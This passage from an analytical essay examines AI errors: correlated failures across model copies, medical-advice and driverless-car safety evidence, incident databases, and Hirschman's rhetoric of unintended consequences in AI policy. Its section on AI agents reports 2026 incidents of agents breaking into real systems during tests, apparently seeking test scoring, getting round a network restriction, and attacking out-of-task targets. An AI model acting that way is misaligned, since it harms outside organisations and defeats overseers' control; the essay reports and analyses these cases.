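I also doubt that bias is a good measure of misalignment. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent errors as a sign that a system is pursuing the wrong goal, but ignorance also produces consistent errors. An AI system that had learned from 1950s doctors that mercury couldn't reach unborn children would have a large bias but an acceptable goal, so any harm it did would be an accident. Some failures the study would attribute to misalignment should therefore be counted as accidents.

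The tests also provide little evidence about systems with badly chosen goals. Every question had a clear right answer, except some open-ended ones for which bias could not be measured, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training goals suited the tasks. They worry that if developers set the wrong goal, the resulting bias would dominate as models became more capable and their other errors shrank. They did not test why variance grows with longer reasoning, although they suggest that small random errors accumulate unless something corrects them.

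If most errors are random, averaging several answers is a fairly simple way to reduce them. With o4-mini, averaging cut the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. An AI system could likewise draft several plans and compare them before acting. But once it has given a patient a drug, it can't undo that and try again.

### A thousand copies

Consistent errors are more dangerous when many copies of a model are in use, because every copy will make the same error in the same situation, whereas random errors will occur at different times and in different places.

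Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same dosing system, and each copy has a 1% chance of a serious error on a given day. Together they average 10 errors a day, whether or not the errors are related. In the middle row of the table, half of each copy's risk comes from a fault that affects all the copies at once.

| How the errors are related | Average errors | Typical day | Chance that all 1,000 copies fail |
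|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | About 10 errors | Practically zero |
| Half shared (kappa about 0.5) | 10 | About 5 errors | 0.5% |
| Fully correlated | 10 | No errors | 1% |

Even a weak correlation increases the variation from day to day. If n copies each have the error rate p, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

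√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

For the 1,000 copies, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 3 if the errors are independent and about 99 if they are fully correlated. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10.

The clustering matters because hospitals can treat only so many patients at once. Say each error gives one patient an overdose, and the hospitals have 50 free intensive-care beds between them. If the errors are independent, there will almost always be enough beds. If they are fully correlated, 950 patients will be without a bed on one day in a hundred, an average of 9.5 a day. The number of overdoses is the same in both cases, but far more people are likely to die in the second.

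An operator who tests the system for a month would probably miss fully correlated errors, because there is a 74% chance that none will occur in 30 days. Independent errors would appear on the first day. But people would notice 1,000 simultaneous overdoses immediately, whereas they might attribute ten scattered ones to bad luck for months.

Copies of an AI system in different hospitals should rarely all fail together, because their patients differ. A fault triggered only by an unusual combination of drugs will do harm only where a patient takes that combination. The greatest danger comes from a trigger that reaches every copy at once, such as a software update or a change in how laboratories report results.

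Human errors can be correlated too, as they were when parents followed the mistaken advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. But people who follow the same guideline still differ in the judgements it doesn't cover. Copies of one model share those judgements as well, so their errors are also correlated in situations that nobody wrote a rule about.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Using models from several companies does not solve this problem, because those models do not fail independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, 71 of which had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard called Helm. When two of these 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly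 among the three wrong options.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

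Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They used an improved version of error consistency that checks whether two models give the same wrong answer and accounts for their confidence. Improving models separately may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

Shared errors also make it harder for one AI to check another. When a model marks other models' answers, it tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark answers from a smaller Qwen model and from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. It judged the smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama 67% of the time, but in a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. The other markers, which included Llama, Gemma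 and Ministral models, also favoured models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of the applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But an applicant whom one model misjudged would have had fewer chances elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

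Two models may also agree on a wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with their design. One wrong option may be especially tempting, or the answer key may be wrong, so that good models agree on the right answer and are marked wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to allow for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often models would pick the same wrong answer to a given question anyway. The models included GPT-5.6, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of Grok, Granite and Hermes, and the questions came from ten families of tests.

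The models still agreed on wrong answers modestly more often than chance would produce. On a scale like kappa's, the excess agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for those with the least similar. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by compressing the models' replies to unrelated open-ended questions, since replies that share patterns can be stored together in less space. Similarity in the replies' meaning predicted shared failures much less well. An operator could use the compression method to choose models that are less likely to fail together, although nobody has yet tested whether a group chosen this way is safer.

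Correlations in forecasting look much higher but are harder to interpret. Spiro gave 568 settled questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. But two forecasters who both knew the true chance of every event would have an error correlation of 1, because their only errors would come from the same unpredictable outcomes.

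The human forecasters' results help separate bad luck from shared faults. Their mean squared error on the same questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so bad luck can explain only about half of the models' error. A correlation of 0.77 suggests that the models shared other errors. They probably made some of these because they lacked news, since Spiro gave them only the questions and some background.

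If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1.3.

A person may therefore be a better check on an AI system than a second AI, at least when the person is competent to judge the answer. This advantage will shrink if people start to rely on the same models. Spiro found that Metaculus forecasters had moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared, but no more than new evidence would explain. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one Spiro estimated.

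Using more than one supplier still helps when the correlation between their models is low. Suppose the 1,000 hospitals divide equally between two suppliers, and each supplier's model has a 1% chance per day of a fault that affects all its copies. Every row again averages 10 failures a day.

| Arrangement | Chance that 500 copies fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | None | 1% |
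| Two suppliers, unrelated faults | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Two suppliers, kappa of 0.1 | 1.78% | 0.11% |
| Two suppliers, kappa of 0.5 | 0.99% | 0.5% |

The second supplier makes a total failure about nine times less likely if kappa is 0.1, but only halves the chance if kappa is 0.5. In every case, hospitals that split their copies between suppliers will have more days when at least some copies fail.

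## What do AI errors in use show so far?

Tests on puzzles and exam questions can show that two models tend to fail together, but they don't measure how many people get hurt when clinics and taxi companies use the models. Measuring that requires counting the harm and comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have begun to do this for medical advice, where the alternatives are a clinician working alone or no treatment, and for driving, where the alternative is a human driver. Most of the errors they count are accidents in the sense used here.

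### Medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For these cases they listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or stopping a drug. Three doctors independently rated each action on a scale from 1, meaning that taking it could do severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

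The study's latest version, from 2026, focuses on 20 well-known language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The table shows how often following a system's advice exactly could cause severe harm.

| Source of the plan | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Best AI system | 2.9% |
| Worst AI system | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

Even the worst system was therefore safer than doing nothing on these cases, and the best removed more than 90% of the danger. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

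More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which a system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Harmful recommendations, which are closer to the cane toad precedent, were much rarer. If they made up a fifth of every system's severe errors, they would affect between roughly 0.6% and 5% of cases. The real range is probably narrower, because omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models.

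One case shows what a harmful recommendation can look like. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to a cancer drug but wanted to continue treatment with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested giving her the drug again, more slowly and with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

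The omission figures probably overstate the harm patients would suffer in practice. An AI grader scored the answers, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. However, the grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of real injury.

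They also ran a randomised study with 101 American general physicians. Each doctor wrote plans for two cases with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. A combined score penalised omissions and harmful recommendations, with more weight on severe ones. Access to AI raised the doctors' scores, but they still scored below the leading models working alone.

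One reason is that the doctors often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's. The doctors and GPT-5.4 therefore missed partly different things. But this comparison used the combined score, so it doesn't show how often a doctor's plan risked severe harm.

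The study also has some evidence on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers changed details that did not affect the right treatment, for instance by adding to a patient's medical history. Every model performed worse, though the drop was smaller for the clinical tools.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Written cases can't show whether patients get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat most patients there without a doctor. A tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read their notes during each visit and warned them if something looked wrong. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her with an infant whose chest made a whooshing sound. She thought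 she would have sent the child home without the tool, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

The trial randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, that range is between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit or a very small harm remains possible.

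The tool seems to have reduced mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool at Penda, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Experts in the randomised trial also judged that diagnoses and treatment plans were better with AI. But many patients in primary care recover whatever the officer prescribes, and others stay ill for reasons outside the clinic's control. Harm may therefore fall much less than errors do.

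Neglected advice was a bigger problem than bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and rejected it completely in 232. The experts thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 cases, and they must have approved the tool's advice in at least 634 of those.

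During the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and six died, but independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. Even with no such harm among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays. The officers could reject any advice they distrusted, so the trial can't show how safe the same model would be if it treated patients by itself.

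### Driverless cars

There is far more data on driving. By June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas.

Three crashes are too few for a precise estimate. If the long-run average for that distance were nearly nine, as few as three could occur by chance, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%, which would still be very large.

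Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. A peer-reviewed article by its own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers only the first 56.7 million miles. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

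| Analysis | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Any crash worth reporting to the police | 68% fewer |

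The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 4% more, although the sample there was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Driverless taxis also often travel empty, so they carry fewer people who could be injured.

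*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on driverless crashes across several companies, provides data for estimating how much the empty cars matter. Among fairly serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 44% of those where the driverless car had a passenger and 14% of those where it was empty. The figure for human-driven cars was 66%. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes. If every driverless car had carried a passenger, injury crashes would have been about 56% more common, and the IIHS's 81% reduction would have been nearer 70%. This rough correction suggests that most of the safety gain is real.

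Driverless cars also crash in different ways from human drivers. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, they were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path, or no other vehicle, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. If Jang's ratio holds here, another driver ran into the Waymo in most of them. A better driving system could prevent only some of those, for example by braking more gently.

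Crash statistics leave out a dangerous driving error unless it leads to a collision. In Austin, the school district recorded 19 occasions on which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

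Waymo updated the software in its whole fleet and said it had finished by November 2025, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, says most of the incidents happened after that. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, is also investigating, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

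Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and nobody can tell from 25 violations whether Waymo's cars do so more often without knowing how many buses they encountered. Unusually, thousands of cars shared one fault and depended on one repair.

A similar pattern may exist at roadworks, although the evidence is weaker. An Albanian news report, Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), says that Waymo recalled vehicles in June because a software fault let them enter closed work zones. California's motor vehicle department banned them from the state's freeways in November after cars entered closed stretches of road.

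### AI agents

AI agents that write and run software have much wider powers than taxis and medical tools, which do one job each. Several agents did real damage in 2026, but most of these cases don't fit the definition of an accident.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed later in July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly.

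The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied similar behaviour in a simulation, and The Next Web reported the results in September. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its hacking safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Disclosure in 2026 | What it affected | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, on the Hugging Face break-in | A real company's systems | Pursuit of an unwanted aim |
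| Anthropic, on break-ins during tests | Three real organisations, with harmful software running on 15 systems | Misconfigured tests |
| OpenAI, on an agent that got round a network restriction in September | The limits on a training run | Pursuit of an unwanted aim |
| UK AI Security Institute, on attacks outside the task | Nothing real, because the targets were simulated | Unwanted behaviour in a test |

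The Anthropic case is the hardest to classify. People with good intentions set up the tests wrongly, which was an ordinary error. The models' part was also an accident if they made an honest mistake, which depends on whether they would have stopped had someone told them that the organisations were real.

The British result fits the earlier point that greater competence makes a misdirected system more dangerous. But it comes from a comparison of only two models, and the version released to users has its safeguards switched on. Citing these cases as evidence that well-meaning AI will blunder confuses two different problems.

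### What incident databases count

Reports of AI failures are easy to find, but they are a poor guide to how often AI fails. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, held more than 300 incidents by 2022. According to McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, most of the reports behind them came from the popular press. The number of reports in such a collection depends on three things:

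reports = number of uses × chance of harm per use × share of harms reported

If people use a system ten times as much, its error rate per use halves, and journalists report twice the share of its errors, then reports rise tenfold even though each use has become safer.

The number of entries also differs from the number of harmful events. McGregor and colleagues define an "incident" as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Later events with the same system, the same causes and similar harm are "variants" of that incident. This saves the editors from handling thousands of nearly identical reports, but a fault that hurt one person and a fault that hurt thousands can each appear as one incident.

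The editors also proposed a separate category of "issues" for harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has detected. They had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but were waiting for a known case of mistaken identity before adding them as incidents. A system can therefore be missing from the incident list either because it is safe or because nobody can document its mistakes.

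Compulsory reporting solves some of these problems. American rules require companies to report driverless crashes, including many that a human driver would never report. Until a change in 2025, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park could count as a crash. Jang removed duplicates and ineligible cases from 3,773 filings, which left 2,450 separate incidents. The IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes in its own sample were serious enough for a typical driver to report.

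Even with these records, researchers can't calculate crash rates for most companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS counted 89 reportable crashes involving Waymo's vehicles and 50 involving those of its rival Cruise, but these counts don't show which company's cars were safer.

The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge from the descriptions whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. In 237 of the 512 cases where another part of the form named a police agency, the model said no because the description never mentioned the police. The model also recognised that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed this, apparently because it followed the company's account. Someone who used AI to summarise incident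 reports could easily reproduce the same slant.

Incident databases are much better at showing that a kind of failure is possible. One well-documented case is enough to show this, and a series of similar cases can show that a repair has not worked, as the school-bus reports seem to.

### Probability, number and severity

Records of AI errors differ in how much they reveal about p, N and s, the three factors of expected harm. For self-driving cars, all three are fairly well known. Human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so the cars would have to drive about 5.6 times as far as the people they replaced to have as many crashes. That is unlikely, because most taxi rides replace trips people would have made anyway. N has no such natural limit for an AI agent that sends messages or edits software.

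The average injury crash was also less severe. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with about 5.7% in its estimate for human drivers, though empty cars may explain part of the difference. These averages can't show how severe a rare fault would be if it affected a whole fleet on the same day, since 271 million ordinary miles may not include such a fault.

In the Kenyan clinics, N was the number of patients who visited, and the tool did not change it. The chance of an error fell, but the estimate of harm was too uncertain to show a clear change. If a later version replaced the officers and made visits much cheaper, N could grow. More people would then get treatment, but a rare harm that a trial of this size would miss could affect hundreds of them.

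For agents, neither p nor N is public. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one harmful event or as 700, but the agents acted together, so one is the better number for judging how often such events occur. One break-in in 10,000 test runs would be alarming, while one in a billion would suggest such events are very rare. Only the developers know how many runs there were. If they published how many tasks their agents carry out and what those agents had permission to do, outsiders could start to calculate rates for agents, as they already can for Waymo's cars.

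## When is a warning of unintended consequences a sound argument?

Without such rates, people who argue about AI policy often rely on warnings of unintended consequences. Some of these warnings are forecasts that somebody could check, while others are habitual objections that people would raise to almost any proposal. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the best-known study of these habitual objections.

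### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Hirschman noticed that opponents of reform seldom attack a popular aim directly. They usually accept the aim and say that the measure won't achieve it. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture he later expanded into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he sorted their objections into three types.

The perversity thesis is that a measure will achieve the opposite of its aim. England's Poor Laws gave relief to people who couldn't support themselves, and critics from Defoe to Malthus said this encouraged idleness and so produced poverty. In 1834 Parliament made the workhouse the only form of relief, and made conditions there harsh enough to deter applicants. The results were so cruel that the argument was discredited for a long time. It returned in the United States, where the political scientist Charles Murray wrote in 1984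 that Americans had "tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead".

The futility thesis is that a measure will change nothing important. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) explains in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* that Hirschman's example was Alexis de Tocqueville, whose work suggested that the French Revolution was a fairly modest change, though it seemed epochal.

The jeopardy thesis is that a measure will undermine an earlier achievement. Friedrich Hayek argued that the welfare state threatened freedom because a government with the exclusive power to provide certain services would have to coerce people. In *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia*, Driver found that mainstream critics of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 used all three arguments.

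A little notation shows how the three are related:

net benefit = B × (1 − k) − J

B is the benefit a measure would have if nobody reacted to it, k is the share of B that side effects cancel, and J is the damage to something else people value.

| Value of k | Result for the original aim | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Better than intended | A welcome surprise |
| 0 | As intended | None |
| Between 0 and 1 | Some improvement remains | Partial offset |
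| 1 | No change | Futility |
| Above 1 | Worse than before | Perversity |

The perversity argument says a reform will make a problem worse, while the futility argument says it will change nothing. These conflict because if society is too rigid for a reform to change it, the reform can't make things much worse either. Hirschman observed that different critics usually make the two arguments. One critic can still be unsure whether a measure will do nothing or backfire, but should also say how likely it is to work.

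Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur. He thought that k was usually between 0 and 1, partly because governments repeat and adjust their policies and so have a good chance of noticing when one backfires. Some measures are also unlikely to provoke a perverse reaction, since hardly anyone would blind themselves to claim a disability benefit. He had studied a Colombian land law of 1936 closely. Most local accounts held that it had caused landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to help, but he found that it had also done considerable good.

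His evidence has the same weakness as a list of famous blunders. He collected memorable warnings and deliberately left open whether most of them were right. The collection shows that people habitually use these arguments, but it can't show how often the arguments are false.

Sunstein used Hirschman's scheme against critics of "nudges", measures such as reminders and default settings that steer people without restricting their choices. Two of those critics, Chater and Loewenstein (2022), replied in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended* that saying a solution backfires "is not reactionary when it is true". They also applied the label to nudges, arguing that these serve companies that want to avoid stricter regulation.

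Pensions are an example of why calling a warning a perversity argument doesn't settle whether it is correct. Sunstein describes an argument by Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes that automatically enrolling workers in a pension can reduce total saving. Suppose half of a company's workers would join by themselves and save 8% of their pay, an average of 4% across all staff. Automatic enrolment brings in 90% of the staff, but if they all accept a default rate of 3%, the average falls to 2.7%. The perversity argument is correct on these numbers, but it is a reason to raise the default rather than abandon automatic enrolment, because a default of 4.5% would bring the average to just over 4%.

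Hirschman described matching habits among reformers in a later essay for The American Prospect. They claim that disaster will follow unless people act at once, that history is on their side, or that their reform can only strengthen earlier ones. Each claim makes it easier to ignore side effects. He advised reformers to look for drawbacks in their own proposals, but to stop when further searching was no longer worthwhile. He also pointed out that nobody can foresee all the remedies that will become available once trouble starts.

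### How the phrase became an argument against regulation

The phrase "unintended consequences" did not always suggest failure. *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) traces how its political meaning changed. Merton stressed that unforeseen results need not be bad, and one of his examples was Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who seek their own profit benefit others. Hayek used the phrase for useful arrangements that nobody designed, above all markets. Popper worried more about unwelcome surprises and recommended small reforms over grand plans, though he supported unemployment insurance and state pensions.

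In the 1960s and 1970s, American neoconservatives applied the idea to the disappointing results of President Lyndon Johnson's social programmes. They mostly argued that nobody knew enough to predict what such programmes would do. Economists at the University of Chicago then supplied a mechanism that critics could use to make predictions. If a policy makes some behaviour cheaper or safer, people will do more of it. Murray combined that reasoning with the word "unintended", and his sponsors promoted his book heavily.

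Until the 1990s, the phrase "unintended consequences" appeared fewer than 100 times in the public statements of each two-year Congress. It appeared more than 1,000 times in each of the 2007–2008 and 2009–2010 Congresses. Members of both parties used it against almost every kind of bill, but Faust thinks conservatives and business representatives used it most consistently. The count doesn't show whether the warnings were right, or how much of the increase came from the expression becoming fashionable.

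Faust finds the modern usage odd because senators who describe in detail the harm a bill will do are predicting a consequence, whereas Merton wrote about consequences that people fail to predict. In de Zwart's terms, the harm would be unintended but not unanticipated. This makes the modern argument easier to check, because a specific prediction can turn out to be wrong. The general warning that "there will be unintended consequences" is true of nearly every action, so it gives no reason to reject any of them.

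A warning about credit cards did turn out to be wrong. Before Congress restricted card companies' fees and practices in 2009, Senator Norm Coleman warned of "a reduction in the availability of credit" to people with poor credit scores. In 2015, the economist Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. They estimated that the law was saving consumers about $11.9 billion a year. They found no evidence that companies had lent less or charged more interest to make up for the lost fees, so k was close to 0 for this law.

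### A test for any warning

Faust concludes that the value of such a warning depends on evidence about the particular policy. Sunstein likewise wants people to test these claims instead of debating them. A sound warning needs four things:

1. A named mechanism, meaning an account of who will do what differently and why that causes harm.
2. Evidence that this mechanism operates in the case at hand or in one very like it.
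3. An estimate of the harm's size compared with the intended benefit.
4. A comparison with what would happen under the best available alternative, including doing nothing.

Plausible mechanisms for unintended harm are easy to invent. In his later essay, Hirschman recalled a plan to collect child support directly from absent fathers' wages. Somebody circulated a long list of ways it might go wrong, such as fathers pressing women to have abortions, taking jobs that paid in cash, or moving to another state under a new name. Hirschman replied that imagining a reaction tells us very little about how many people will react that way. A language model can now write such a list for any proposal in seconds, which makes such lists even weaker evidence.

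Economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety is the classic case on which to try the test. New federal rules required carmakers to install seat belts and other protection. Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer would take more risks. He fitted a statistical model to deaths up to 1965, projected it forward and compared the projection with actual deaths under the rules. Fewer people died inside cars than the model predicted, but more pedestrians died, and total deaths were about the same as predicted, so k in the notation above was about 1. Sunstein points out that this is a finding of futility, although people often cite it as one of perversity.

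Peltzman's claim easily meets the first requirement because its mechanism is clear and believable. There is also some evidence for the mechanism. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Ordinary drivers may respond much less because they aren't racing.

The claim overstates the size of the effect. Other researchers repeatedly challenged Peltzman's results, which depended on a projection of what would have happened without the rules. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) had better data, because American states introduced compulsory seat-belt laws at different times and surveys recorded how many people wore belts. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

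Arithmetic also suggests that a full offset is unlikely. A seat belt cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of death in a crash by about 45%. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people killed on the roads are in cars, the other 20 are pedestrians or cyclists, and everyone in a car starts wearing a belt. If people drive as before, deaths fall from 100 to 64. To cancel the benefit, drivers would have to become careless enough to cause 56% more crashes of the same severity. Hirschman used the same example and thought belts were quite unlikely to increase total deaths.

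The alternative to a law matters too. Only about 14% of Americans wore seat belts in the early 1980s, before the first state law required it, and more than 90% did by the 2020s. Leaving people to protect themselves would therefore have given up most of the benefit.

### Warnings on every side of AI policy

People now use the same form of argument against deploying AI, against regulating it and against pausing its development.

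The Project Syndicate article on AI regulation gives the general warning about new technology. It reasons from past inventions to AI without identifying how any particular system would cause harm, so its argument can't show that a hospital or a taxi company should refuse to use an AI system. The argument does support the article's modest proposal of small experiments, which would supply the missing evidence.

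California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He warned that the bill could "give the public a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. This is a perversity argument with the same mechanism as Peltzman's, in which people take less care because they feel protected. Newsom also warned that the bill might hold back useful innovation, which is a jeopardy argument.

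Newsom gave no estimate of either effect. If large and small models posed equal danger and the bill had cut the danger from large ones by 20%, false security would have had to raise the danger from small ones by more than 20% for the bill to do harm overall. That is possible, but someone would have to explain which precautions people would have dropped. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It uses the same computing-power threshold, so his objection about smaller models applies to it too.

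In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose named several mechanisms by which a pause could backfire. It would slow safety researchers, who learn by working with the newest models. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap once it ended. Work might also move to countries with weaker rules. To support the first claim, she argued that research on controlling AI had achieved little before today's large models existed. That evidence is relevant but weak, because far fewer people worked on the problem then.

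If the computing power available for training doubled every six months during a two-year pause, the first model afterwards could use 16 times as much as the last one before it. But without a pause, developers would have reached that level at least as soon. The harm would come from skipping the models in between, from which people might have learned how things go wrong. A fair comparison would weigh that loss against what researchers, companies and governments could do with two extra years. Belrose's warning satisfies the first requirement well, the second partly and the third hardly at all. Its strength also depends on how the pause is designed, because limiting chip production would make the leap in computing power smaller.

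The debate in 2026 has been similar. Whether the warning in *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* is right depends on how many users would switch to less restricted models because of tight restrictions. Suppose the restrictions halve the harm done by each user who stays, while each user who leaves does twice as much harm as before. Total harm then rises only if more than a third of users leave. Researchers could test the warning by measuring how many do.

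Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes new laws for new technologies in general. He argues that large companies influence the rules meant to restrain them, that legislators lack the detailed knowledge to write good rules, and that rules go out of date because agencies find them so laborious to change. A general argument against technology laws cannot establish how large these effects would be for a particular law, since a duty to report accidents and a ban on a product impose very different burdens.

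Dickinson offers a better alternative than most critics do. He wants courts to apply existing law on injury, contract and crime, which they can adapt case by case. This should work reasonably well when a driverless car hits someone and the cause is clear. It is a poor remedy for harms that appear as slowly as those of asbestos, or for small injuries that nobody traces to an AI system.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether people will correct a bad rule. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser respond to people who want to wait by arguing that legislators can change a law as they learn more. They cite the early days of steam trains, when authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. They think a regulator who makes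 such a mistake with AI should notice it and revise the rules.

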